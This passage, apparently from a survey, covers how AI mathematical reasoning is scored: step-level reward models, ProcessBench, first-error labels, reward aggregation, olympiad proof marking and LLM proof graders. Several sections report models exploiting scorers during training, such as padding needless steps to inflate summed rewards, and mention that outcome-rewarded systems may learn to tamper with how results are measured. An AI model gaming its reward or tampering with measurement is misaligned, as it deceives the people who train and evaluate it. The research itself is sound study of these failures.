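PRM800K was less useful for testing scorers. In the second phase of its test set, every solution stops at the first wrong step, which reveals where the error is. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted only 90 complete solutions suitable for such a test, and built a set of 3,400 solutions for which a scorer has to name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct.

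In one case, the solver has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, then wrongly uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ) instead of cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). The first two steps are right, and the third is the first error.

Three to five experts labelled each solution, and the team kept it only if three of them agreed. The team discarded about 30% for lack of agreement, so the remaining cases are probably easier than average, and scores on them may overstate how well the scorers perform. The experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about correct ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sources, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

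The labels also gave another measurement of false acceptance. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Llama and Qwen models of 2024 or earlier, so the increase with difficulty is more informative now than the exact rates.

ProcessBench combines two accuracies into one score. If a scorer finds the exact first error in a share a of the flawed solutions, and accepts a share b of the correct ones, its F1 score is

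2ab/(a + b).

A scorer that accepts everything has b = 1 but a = 0, so it scores 0. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best score in 2024, 87.9 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

### Why the labels stop at the first error

After a mistake, it is no longer clear what "correct" means. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds x = 2 when x should be 3, then does valid algebra with the wrong value. The later steps follow from the earlier ones but are false. In "Missing friction", one later step, H = ½gt², is true whatever the acceleration, while another, v² = 2gL sin θ, is correctly deduced from a false premise.

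Labellers need a convention for steps that come after an error. Exam boards allow follow-through, which gives credit for correct work based on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong, because a competition proof must be right throughout to earn full marks. Uesato and colleagues mark every step after the error as incorrect, even those that don't depend on it, such as H = ½gt². That is reasonable if the label means "the solution is correct so far", but not if it is a judgement on the step itself. Stopping at the first error avoids the choice and spares experts from reading the rest.

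*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the work of AI agents that use tools. It reports the share of all steps that the model labels correctly and the share of tasks on which the model finds the first error. The second measure depends less on how mistakes spread and does not give long tasks extra weight.

Stopping at the first error creates another problem when the solver notices the mistake and repairs it, because credit ends at the mistake even if the finished argument is sound. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a later step to count as good if it corrects an earlier one. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model condense the solution, leaving out abandoned attempts, and then looks for an error in what remains. A repaired mistake then does not lower the score, but the score depends on the summary being faithful.

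### Finding the first error in 2026

ProcessBench is still in use, although part of the task is now easy for newer models. Wu and colleagues tested several open models from 2025 on finding the exact step containing the error, coming within one step of it, and noticing that the solution had an error at all. Without a reference answer, gpt-oss-120b had F1 scores of 80.3, 86.6 and 94.2 respectively, which suggests that noticing an error is much easier than locating it. These scores don't show that the model is worse than o1-mini, because ProcessBench defines F1 differently.

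*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter scorer that also reads the later steps before judging each one. The highest figure in the paper's comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. But the comparison includes no leading model from 2026, so it isn't strong evidence of how well the best current systems can do.

Their scorer addresses the difficulty with repaired mistakes by also using the steps that come later. A scorer given only the solution so far may mark an exploratory step as the first error, even though later steps make good use of it. In the team's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the scorer marked the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

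Process reward models can perform much worse on harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on these solutions.

| Judge | Is the whole solution correct? | Which step is the first error? |
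|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The weaker judges mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. One model accepted x + 44 as the simplified form of a sum that was actually x + 59, and rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area over a quibble about which side was the length. The team could make a judge stricter by altering its internal activations, but doing this uniformly made it reject more correct solutions as well as catch more errors.

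Such mistakes affect first-error credit especially strongly, because one false rejection removes the credit for every later step. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps at random. A flawless ten-step solution would score 0.95 on average if every accepted step counted, but only 0.76 under first-error credit, and a flawless 20-step solution would average 0.61. Placing the first error one step too early or too late matters much less, since it changes the score of a ten-step solution by 0.1.

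### Turning step scores into one number

A process reward model usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1. To find the first error, researchers pick a threshold and take the first step whose score falls below it. To rank whole solutions or train a model, they have to combine the scores, and how they do so affects the results.

Suppose a correct solution has four steps, each scored 0.9. A flawed solution differs only in its second step, which is wrong and scores 0.1. Each solution also has a padded version, in which four true but unnecessary restatements of the question, each scored 0.99, are inserted before the last step.

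| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Sum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| Sound, padded | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 7.56 | 0.90 |
| Flawed | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| Flawed, padded | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 6.76 | 0.90 |

The sum increases so much with length that the padded, flawed solution scores higher than the short, sound one. The mean is less sensitive to padding, but nine restatements instead of four would raise the flawed solution's mean to just above 0.90. Padding cannot raise the minimum, and it slightly lowers the product.

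The last column looks useless because each score in this example applies only to its own step. If each score instead estimates whether all the steps so far are correct, as with Uesato and colleagues' labels, the last score should stay low after an error, and using it makes sense.

Combining step scores can also help train the model that produces them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains step scorers using only whether each whole solution succeeded, without step labels, and tests different ways of pooling the step scores. On ProcessBench, its method's average F1 was 5.5% higher than that of the next best outcome-trained method for one 7-billion-parameter model, and 21.7% higher for a smaller one.

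### When models exploit the scores

A scorer that ranks finished solutions reasonably well can still be a poor reward, because training pushes a model toward whatever the scorer overrates. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used existing step scorers in reinforcement learning and found that rewards kept rising while answer accuracy fell. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit a scorer's systematic faults without reasoning any better.

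Adding needless steps is the simplest way to inflate a reward that sums the step scores, because restating the question earns almost as much reward as solving it. Clipping removes the incentive to add such steps by capping the reward for a good step, for example at zero. In the table above, one could subtract 0.9 from every score and replace any positive result with zero. Both sound solutions would then get 0 and both flawed ones −0.8, however much padding they contained. Using the minimum step score as the reward has a similar effect.

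Both remedies favour solutions that stop early, as does the second bias of first-error credit. A solution with one safe line scored 0.99 has a higher minimum than a complete solution with steps scored 0.9. With clipping, a blank page gets 0, the highest reward available. Training therefore also needs a reward for finishing the problem, and the obvious choice is to base it on the final answer.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues build the final answer into the step scores. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The scorer estimates h(t), the chance that step t enters such a state if the earlier steps have not. The chance of getting through all T steps safely is

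S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards add up to log S(T), so the sum and the product give the same ranking. A reward can never be positive, which means that padding cannot help. Training pushes S(T) up for solutions with right answers and down for the rest, so an unfinished solution should score poorly too.

In beam search, where the scorer chooses which partial solutions to continue, CRM did better than the older kinds of scorer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 candidates, CRM reached 64.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary process reward model. Choosing among finished solutions was harder. When a smaller model made 128 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right on 90.2% of the problems, but CRM picked a right one on only 56.6%, and the ordinary process reward model on 54.6%.

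In reinforcement learning, CRM was more resistant to exploitation and performed about as well as rewards from checking the final answer, without needing reference answers during this stage. But it is trained on solutions labelled by their final answers, so it also learns the false acceptances in those labels. "Cancelling errors" reaches 1.2 m, so it would be labelled as never having entered a wrong state.

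### Scoring an opening by its usefulness

CRM is one of several methods that score the first steps of a solution by the outcomes they lead to. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often the final answer is right. The reward for a step can then be the change in that success rate.

Suppose a model solves the ramp problem 40% of the time from scratch. If restating the question leaves that rate unchanged, the restatement scores zero. If writing F3 raises the rate to 80%, that step scores 40 points, while writing a = g sin θ might lower the rate from 40% to 5% and lose 35 points. The unfinished version of "other route" would get most of the available credit, which is closer to an examiner's view than the full marks it gets under first-error credit.

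"Cancelling errors" shows that this approach can give its highest usefulness score to the second of two mistakes. After the first mistake, v² = aL, correct reasoning leads to the wrong answer, so the success rate drops. The second mistake, H = ¼gt², makes the right answer reachable again and so receives a large reward.

CRM avoids that reward because its S(t), the estimated chance of still being on course after step t, is a product of numbers no greater than 1 and so never rises. This also means that CRM cannot reward a breakthrough, since even the best step only leaves the estimate unchanged. CRM is therefore closer to a first-error scorer with probabilities than to a measure of progress.

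Zheng and colleagues raise two further objections to labels based on success rates. The labels depend on the model that completes the solutions, so a good step can look bad if that model cannot continue from it. The completions may also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which was common on the hardest ProcessBench problems. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels, although the two used different base models.

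### Progressive Point Matching

On a very hard problem, a model's success rate may stay at zero whatever it writes. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) measure progress against a reference solution instead. They use a language model to extract a list of "reasoning points", such as lemmas or intermediate results, ending with the final answer. They then divide each attempt into segments and reward each segment by the number of new points it reaches.

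Simply counting the points reached would repeat the faults of step matching, which ranks "missing friction" above "other route", so Fu and colleagues add a rule they call shortcutting. Under this rule, a point also counts as reached once the solution has reached every point that depends on it. A solution that reaches the answer therefore earns credit for all the points.

On the ramp problem, shortcutting gives all five solutions the same scores as ancestor credit, because each formula in the dependency graph leads directly to only one other. The two rules differ when a formula leads directly to two others. If F1 also led to a second result that the student never found, ancestor credit would still award F1 after a match on F3, while shortcutting would require both results.

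Under this rule, partial credit does not change the goal of training if some policy (a way of choosing what to write) always reaches the answer. The rewards for the segments add up to the number of points reached by the end, which is at most n, and an attempt gets all n only if it reaches the answer. So the policies that maximise these rewards are exactly those that maximise the number of right answers.

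The proof depends on that condition. A policy that writes out a correct solution would meet it, but a real model may be unable to learn such a policy for every problem. Suppose one strategy always reaches five of six points but never the answer, while another gets the answer half the time and otherwise reaches one point. The first averages 5 points and the second 3.5, so training would favour the strategy that never succeeds. The theorem also does not address false acceptance.

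The expected benefit is faster learning. Fu and colleagues analyse the signal-to-noise ratio of training, which compares the average update with its random variation. If a model reaches each of n points with probability p once it has the prerequisites, the ratio for final-answer rewards is proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, going from 10 points to 40 reduces the ratio about 28-fold. The same increase only halves the ratio when the whole attempt is rewarded by its fraction of points, and rewarding each segment separately can do better.

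Experiments on three kinds of artificial problem were consistent with this analysis. As the team added more intermediate points, training with final-answer rewards needed exponentially more attempts, and the new method's advantage grew. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, training on final answers made no progress, but training on intermediate points raised the success rate when the model was allowed longer responses.

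The analysis assumes that difficulty is spread evenly over the points, but in many hard problems most of it lies in one idea. If every attempt stops just before that idea, all of them earn the same total, and the model does not learn how to get past it. A valid approach that avoids the reference points also earns nothing until it reaches the answer.

### The case for rewarding outcomes only

Supporters of rewarding only final answers can argue that training needs no other signal. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on final answers had almost the same final-answer error as one trained on worked solutions, with at most four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier work in which step rewards improved only slightly on outcome rewards. Fu and colleagues add that a model can write correct steps without getting closer to the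 goal, so maximising the correctness of steps may not maximise success.

A scorer trained on outcomes may learn to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used the scorer's predictions as the reward instead of the final answer, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

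Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. That assumption is fair for grade-school problems, but on the hardest ProcessBench problems, half the solutions with right answers contained an error. An outcome reward would therefore reinforce many bad arguments, as it did in the experiments on miracle steps. Uesato and colleagues also see a safety argument for judging each action separately, because a system rewarded only for results may learn to tamper with how people measure them.

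They generally advise using outcomes when they can be tested reliably and completely, and supervising the process otherwise. A proof has no separate answer to test, and 78.5% of the solutions in Hard2Verify are to open-ended questions of this kind.

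## Olympiad proofs marked from 0 to 7

A typical mathematics olympiad problem states the conclusion and asks for a proof, so there is no final answer to match. Even when a problem asks for an answer, a correct one may earn no points without a proof. Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and many similar contests read the whole argument and score each problem in whole points from 0 to 7.

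### Few marks in the middle

Marks cluster near the two ends of the 0 to 7 scale. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, explains how to write a marking scheme for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), which publishes its schemes. By tradition, a contestant who has essentially solved the problem gets 5 to 7 points, and one who has not gets 0 to 2. Marks of 3 and 4 are rare and mostly occur on two-part problems, or when it is hard to say whether the contestant has solved the problem.

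*USA IMO/EGMO TST 2024 Statistics* (Chen, Goel and Gu, 2024) gives the marks of 50 students on six problems from the tests used to select American teams, and the totals show the same pattern.

| Mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times given | 108 | 33 | 7 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 109 |

One problem received 20 of the 24 marks of 3 or 4. On the other five problems, only 4 of the 250 marks were in that range.

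Marking schemes avoid middle scores by not simply adding up the points for each part. If a problem has two halves, a contestant may get 2 points for solving either half but 7 for solving both, which markers write as "2 + 2 = 7". An unfinished solution with several useful observations often gets only the points for the most valuable one. The deduction for omitting a step can also differ from the credit for completing only that step. For example, a contestant may lose 1 point for omitting the easy first case of a proof by induction, but get nothing for proving only that case.

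Chen wants the total score to reflect how many problems a contestant has solved. Suppose Alice solves two problems and gets 14 points. Bob also solves two, but gets another 5 points for an unfinished third because its marker was generous. Bob's lead then depends on how one person wrote the marking scheme for that problem. The usual objection to strict marking is that it discourages students who solve few problems. American markers give little partial credit, while the IMO gives more.

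Generous schemes can also change how contestants spend their time. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2024) calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it would encourage a contestant to do something other than solve as many problems as possible. The marking scheme for one problem at the 2018 IMO gave a point for showing that no term of a certain sequence could be zero. A coach who knows this has a reason to teach students to look for such points. Chen argues that IMO schemes are increasingly additive, dividing the seven points into separate pieces, and that this makes them easier to exploit.

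On the ramp problem, a marker following the stricter tradition would give "other route" 7 and "bare formula" 0. The unfinished version of "other route" would probably get 6, since it lacks only a line of algebra. The marks for "missing friction" and "cancelling errors" depend on whether the marker thinks the student has essentially solved the problem. "Missing friction" might get 5 or 6 if leaving out friction is a slip, but at most 2 if friction was the main difficulty. The correct answer in "cancelling errors" hardly helps, because the marker is judging the argument.

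### A scheme that pays for results

Problem 1 of USEMO (2024) starts with 1001 stacks of coins, containing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1001 coins. In each move, the player chooses two non-empty stacks and removes the greatest common divisor of their sizes from each. For example, stacks of 6 and 4 coins would each lose 2. The player may choose each pair only once. Contestants must find the largest possible number of moves.

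The answer is 250,500, and the first half of the proof gives a procedure that achieves it. The player pairs the largest stack with the stacks of 1000, 999, 998 coins and so on. The two sizes always differ by one, so each stack loses one coin. After 1000 moves the largest stack has one coin left, and the player sets it aside. The others now contain from 0 to 999 coins, and the player repeats the process for 998 moves, then 996, and so on. The total is 1000 + 998 + … + 2 = 250,500.

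The second half shows that no procedure can do better. The 500 smallest stacks contain 125,250 coins, and every move that uses one of these stacks removes at least one of those coins, so there are at most 125,250 such moves. All other moves use two of the 501 larger stacks, which form 125,250 pairs. The total is again 250,500.

The official scheme adds the marks for the two halves. In the table, n is the number of stacks.

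| What the contestant proves | Points |
|---|---|
| A procedure whose number of moves grows in proportion to n² | 1 |
| A procedure that falls short of n²/4 by at most a fixed multiple of n | 2 |
| A procedure with 250,500 moves | 4 |
| Any upper limit below 250,750 | 1 |
| An upper limit of 250,500 | 3 |

A contestant's score is the highest mark earned in the first three rows plus the higher mark earned in the last two. The figure of 250,750 comes from a simple count, since there are 501,501 coins and each move removes at least two. This limit is only 0.1% above the correct one, but it earns nothing because it needs no real idea. Any improvement on it earns a point, whatever the method.

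Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had language models write marking schemes for olympiad problems, including this one. Unlike the official scheme, the models' version divided the partial credit among the steps of the official solution. Suppose such a scheme gives a point for separating the 500 smallest stacks from the rest. One contestant can earn it without proving any limit, while another who proves a limit of 250,600 by a different argument may get nothing. The official scheme gives the first contestant 0 and the second 1.

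The difference resembles the one between step matching and a marking scheme that allows other methods. A scheme based on results works well here because weaker and stronger bounds are easy to compare. Many proofs have no intermediate results that can be ranked this way, so their schemes have to list particular claims.

### ProofBench and its machine-written schemes

Ma and colleagues built the ProofBench dataset from 145 problems in six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a solution to every problem. Five experts with olympiad or similar experience marked the 435 solutions from 0 to 7. They used a marking scheme written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for each problem as a guide rather than a checklist, so they could give credit for other valid methods.

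During development, the experts complained mainly that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma, definition or formula, without requiring a proof or any sign that it helped. Chen also advises giving nothing for mentioning a theorem, though applying it to a particular object and drawing a useful conclusion can earn a point. The experts also found that partial credit usually followed the official solution, that schemes deducted points for small calculation errors despite instructions not to, and that the points always added up to seven, unlike those in real contests.

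The team revised its instructions in response, so not all the complaints apply to the final schemes. The experts judged about 85% of these reasonable and of high quality. The published example, for a problem about polynomials, gives no credit for merely naming theorems. But it still follows the reference solution in four steps worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, so a solution that stops after the second step gets 3, a mark that human schemes usually don't give.

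The experts marked 41% of the solutions more than once, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is good agreement for partial credit, but the shared scheme probably helped. If a scheme undervalues an unusual method, two markers may agree on a mark that is too low.

### Finding an error and pricing it

Ma and colleagues then tested six models as markers. Information about the problem made a large difference. Given the reference solution and the marking scheme, o3 differed from the experts by 0.96 points on average and had almost no overall bias. Given neither, it differed by 1.68 points on average, and its marks were 0.92 points too high overall. GPT-4o, also given neither, differed by 3.0 points on average.

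Without help, o3 was especially unreliable at marking weak work, giving proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. A marker who doesn't know what a full proof requires can mistake several pages of true statements for progress.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found the same weakness. The lead author had also led "Brains vs. Bytes", the earlier study in which models judged olympiad solutions poorly. The new study used two sets of solutions:

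- 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems shortlisted for the IMO, which experts marked on a four-point scale
- 385 solutions by various models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, with human marks from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find every error in a solution and mark it from 0 to 7, without a reference. It separated essentially correct solutions from the rest quite well, but tended to give too many points to solutions worth 0 to 4.

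On the MathArena solutions, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks but differed from them by 2.3 points on average. Giving every solution the average mark would have reduced that error to 1.9 points.

Assigning partial credit is harder than detecting errors. One serious mistake is enough to show that a proof is incorrect, but to decide whether it deserves 1 point or 4, the marker must judge whether the approach can succeed and how difficult the missing part is. Mahdavi and colleagues note that a model may be able to solve a problem by one method yet be unable to assess how far an attempt by another method has progressed.

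One remedy is to collect many human solutions from an online forum and group them by method. The model finds the group closest to the submission, identifies the main ideas in that method and divides seven points among them before marking the work. This reportedly agrees better with human marks than a single reading does. It extends the use of several reference solutions, but a submission with an original method will still have no matching group.

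#### Planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on solutions with known faults. To make each of the 48 solutions, the team took a reference solution to one of the six 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target mark and planted errors that would lose the right number of points. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point on 85%.

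Among other measures, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one marker gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each marker gave each mark as often as before but to solutions chosen at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Unlike correlation, κ falls if one marker is consistently two points more generous. The experts reached a κ of 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models.

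Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, prompts a model to write an argument for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each proposed mark is. After trying each mark once, the program returns repeatedly to marks with high ratings or few ratings so far. They report that this raised κ by 26.4% and reduced the marking error by 14% compared with ProofGrader, the best method from the ProofBench study.

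Planting errors lets researchers control what the marker has to find, but it narrows the test. Every solution begins as the official one, so the results are weak evidence of how well a marker handles other methods of solution. The altered solutions are also complete proofs, whereas most real failures are unfinished attempts. An error in a fundamental step loses points for later steps too, so little credit is available for work that follows correctly from the error.

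The next table compares how often different markers came within one point of an expert's mark.

| Marker | Solutions | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | ProofBench | 87.5% |
| o3, with reference and scheme | ProofBench | 76.5% |
| o3, with neither | ProofBench | 49.5% |
| Another expert | Planted errors | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with neither | IMO shortlist | 50.0% |
| The most common mark every time | IMO shortlist | 31% |
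| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with neither | MathArena | 31.7% |
| The most common mark every time | MathArena | 56% |

Agreement within one point needs a baseline, as the last row shows. On the MathArena solutions, a program that never read a proof would score higher than Gemini on this measure, even though the researchers had already removed most of the solutions marked 0. The o3 and Gemini results come from 2025 models, so they are better evidence of which marks are hard to assign than of what the best models can do now.

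### Averages and single marks

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations. Its benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. ProofAutoGrader, which is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each solution using a reference solution and a marking scheme. It can give only four marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect attempt. Human experts marked the same solutions and could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

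The team compared the average human and automatic marks of 14 models. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

Each of these averages covers 30 problems, so marks that are too high on some problems can cancel marks that are too low on others. Suppose the true averages of the models have a standard deviation of s, and each automatic mark has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between the true and automatic averages over n problems is about

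r = s / √(s² + σ²/n).

On the basic problems, the 14 models' average marks from human graders ranged from 12% to 89% of full marks, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the random errors in single marks have a standard deviation σ of 2 points, which would make those marks very unreliable, the correlation r is still about 0.98. A σ of about 2.6 points would lower r to the reported 0.96. The real errors may be smaller and less independent than this, but the correlation alone cannot rule out errors of that size.

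Luong and colleagues likewise recommend ProofAutoGrader for comparing models, with human checks for individual marks. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 solutions into the four categories without a reference solution or marking scheme. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, because the categories were about equally common.

ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" and "partial" solutions, which score 0 and 1. A one-point error hardly affects a model's average, but it matters more when testing whether a weak model has begun to make progress, because that model's scores are mostly zeros and ones.

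Averages can also hide a marker's preference for a particular model. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own family's proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. A leaderboard with Gemini as the only marker would give Gemini an advantage over o3 of about 1.5 points per problem. The o3 marker scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low and did not favour itself.

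### Proofs by another route

Chen recommends that human markers use a separate scheme for each common approach to a problem and give the contestant the highest mark from any one of them. When a solution fits none of the schemes, the decision goes to the problem captain, who is in charge of marking that problem. The captain sees all the unusual cases and can treat them consistently. According to Luong and colleagues, solutions that fall completely outside the scheme are rare at olympiads.

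An automatic marker needs instructions for these cases. MathArena and QED-Nano, a project to train a small model to write proofs, both tell the marker to map a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints in the scheme and to give points only for claims that the solution justifies. On the ramp problem, a checkpoint for finding the speed from F1 and F2 would also cover finding it from energy, so "other route" would lose no points. "Bare formula" would get no points for writing d = vt without using it.

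Markers need both principles. A marker that accepts equivalent checkpoints without asking for justification may give points for irrelevant work, while one that asks for justification but looks only for the listed claims will deny credit to valid alternatives, as step matching does.

Ma and colleagues found some evidence that flexible grading helps. They compared an instruction that allowed equivalent checkpoints with a strict one that penalized any departure from the scheme. The table shows the average error in points, the bias, and Kendall's tau for the ranking of each problem's solutions.

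| Model and instruction | Average error | Bias | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.502 |
| o3, strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini, flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini, strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.475 |

The strict instruction lowered all three models' marks by about 0.3 points and made them worse at ranking solutions. The team concludes that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly and weaker ones need firmer rules. A simpler explanation is that the instruction partly corrected o4-mini's and Gemini's overly generous marking without improving their judgement.

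The comparison covers all solutions together, so it doesn't show how either instruction affects the ones with unusual methods. In one case from IMO-ProofBench, a model solved a geometry problem by a method that neither the reference nor the scheme covered. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain segment keeps a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked. The human marker gave 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

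ProofAutoGrader's instructions may make this kind of mistake more likely. They allow the 1-point mark only for progress that the scheme mentions, so an unfinished solution by an unlisted method normally gets 0, however far it got. This is stricter than mapping the solution to equivalent checkpoints. In another case, ProofAutoGrader was too lenient. It missed the error in a solution that argued that B must be at least C because A is at least B and at least C.

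ProofGrader also marks some solutions too high and others too low. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions where its marks differed substantially from the experts'. It sometimes overmarked work whose structure resembled the marking scheme, even when the central claims were false. It also undermarked some correct proofs because of an early misstep, or deducted points twice for one flaw. An instruction to reward only justified claims cannot help if the marker mistakes an unjustified claim for a justified one.

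### Marks as a training signal

Partial marks are useful for choosing among several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 on the experts' marks, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a marker that could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. A right-or-wrong marker cannot choose between two proofs it rejects, even if one is nearly complete. A conference poster by Ma and colleagues describes a solution to a 2025 IMO problem that experts marked 6. It had a small arithmetic slip, and the right-or-wrong marker discarded it.

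The same poster reports that QED-Nano used ProofGrader's method of marking against a scheme as its reward in reinforcement learning. Training this way produced a model with only 4 billion parameters that could write olympiad-level proofs, and it did not need large numbers of human markers. Such marks can therefore work as a reward, but this does not show that they are accurate, because a model can improve even when some of its rewards are wrong. ProofGrader also tends to favour proofs that resemble the scheme, and models have exploited similar faults in rewards for individual steps.

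How much a scale gives for partial progress affects what a model learns. Of the two strategies in the discussion of Progressive Point Matching, one always reaches five of six intermediate points but never finishes, while the other finishes half the time and otherwise reaches one point. An additive scheme out of 7 would give them averages of about 5.8 and 4.1 marks, so training would favour the one that never solves the problem. If an unsolved problem is worth at most 2 marks, the first strategy averages no more than 2 and the second at least 3.5. The olympiad tradition of giving little for partial progress therefore makes a better reward in this case.

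Low marks still need to be accurate, because the advantage formula from the first section divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so only their relative differences matter. If four attempts get 0, 0, 1 and 1, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0, 0, 7 and 7. On a problem that a model never solves, the difference between 0 and 1 is the whole training signal, and ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial". An error that barely changes a model's benchmark average could reverse what the model learns from a hard problem.

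### After full marks

The best AI systems solved five of the six IMO problems in 2025, and AI systems scored full marks in 2026. A seven-point scale can't distinguish between systems that score 7 on every problem, so partial credit at the olympiad now matters mainly for smaller models. Partial credit also matters for research problems, where even the best systems still leave some proofs incomplete.

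In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten research-level mathematics problems held in June 2026, the best system solved "six or seven". The range means that at least one proof could reasonably count as either solved or unsolved. Olympiad markers try to settle such cases by giving at least 5 points or at most 2.

The traditional olympiad standard, as vEnhance describes it, gives 6 points for a tiny slip that the contestant could repair and 5 for a small gap away from the central idea. Applying this standard to a research proof would mean asking whether the missing argument is routine or contains the real difficulty. That is harder to judge when the problem is new. An olympiad marker has an official solution and often hundreds of other attempts for comparison, while a research proof may depend on a claim that only a few specialists can assess.

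The scale also determines how much a borderline proof matters. In a set of ten problems, one disputed proof changes the result by 10% of the total if the judges count solved problems. If they mark each proof from 0 to 7, raising its mark from 2 to 5 adds 3 points out of 70, or about 4%. Marking from 0 to 7 makes the total less sensitive to a single decision, but a mathematician who wants to use the theorem still needs to know whether the proof is complete.
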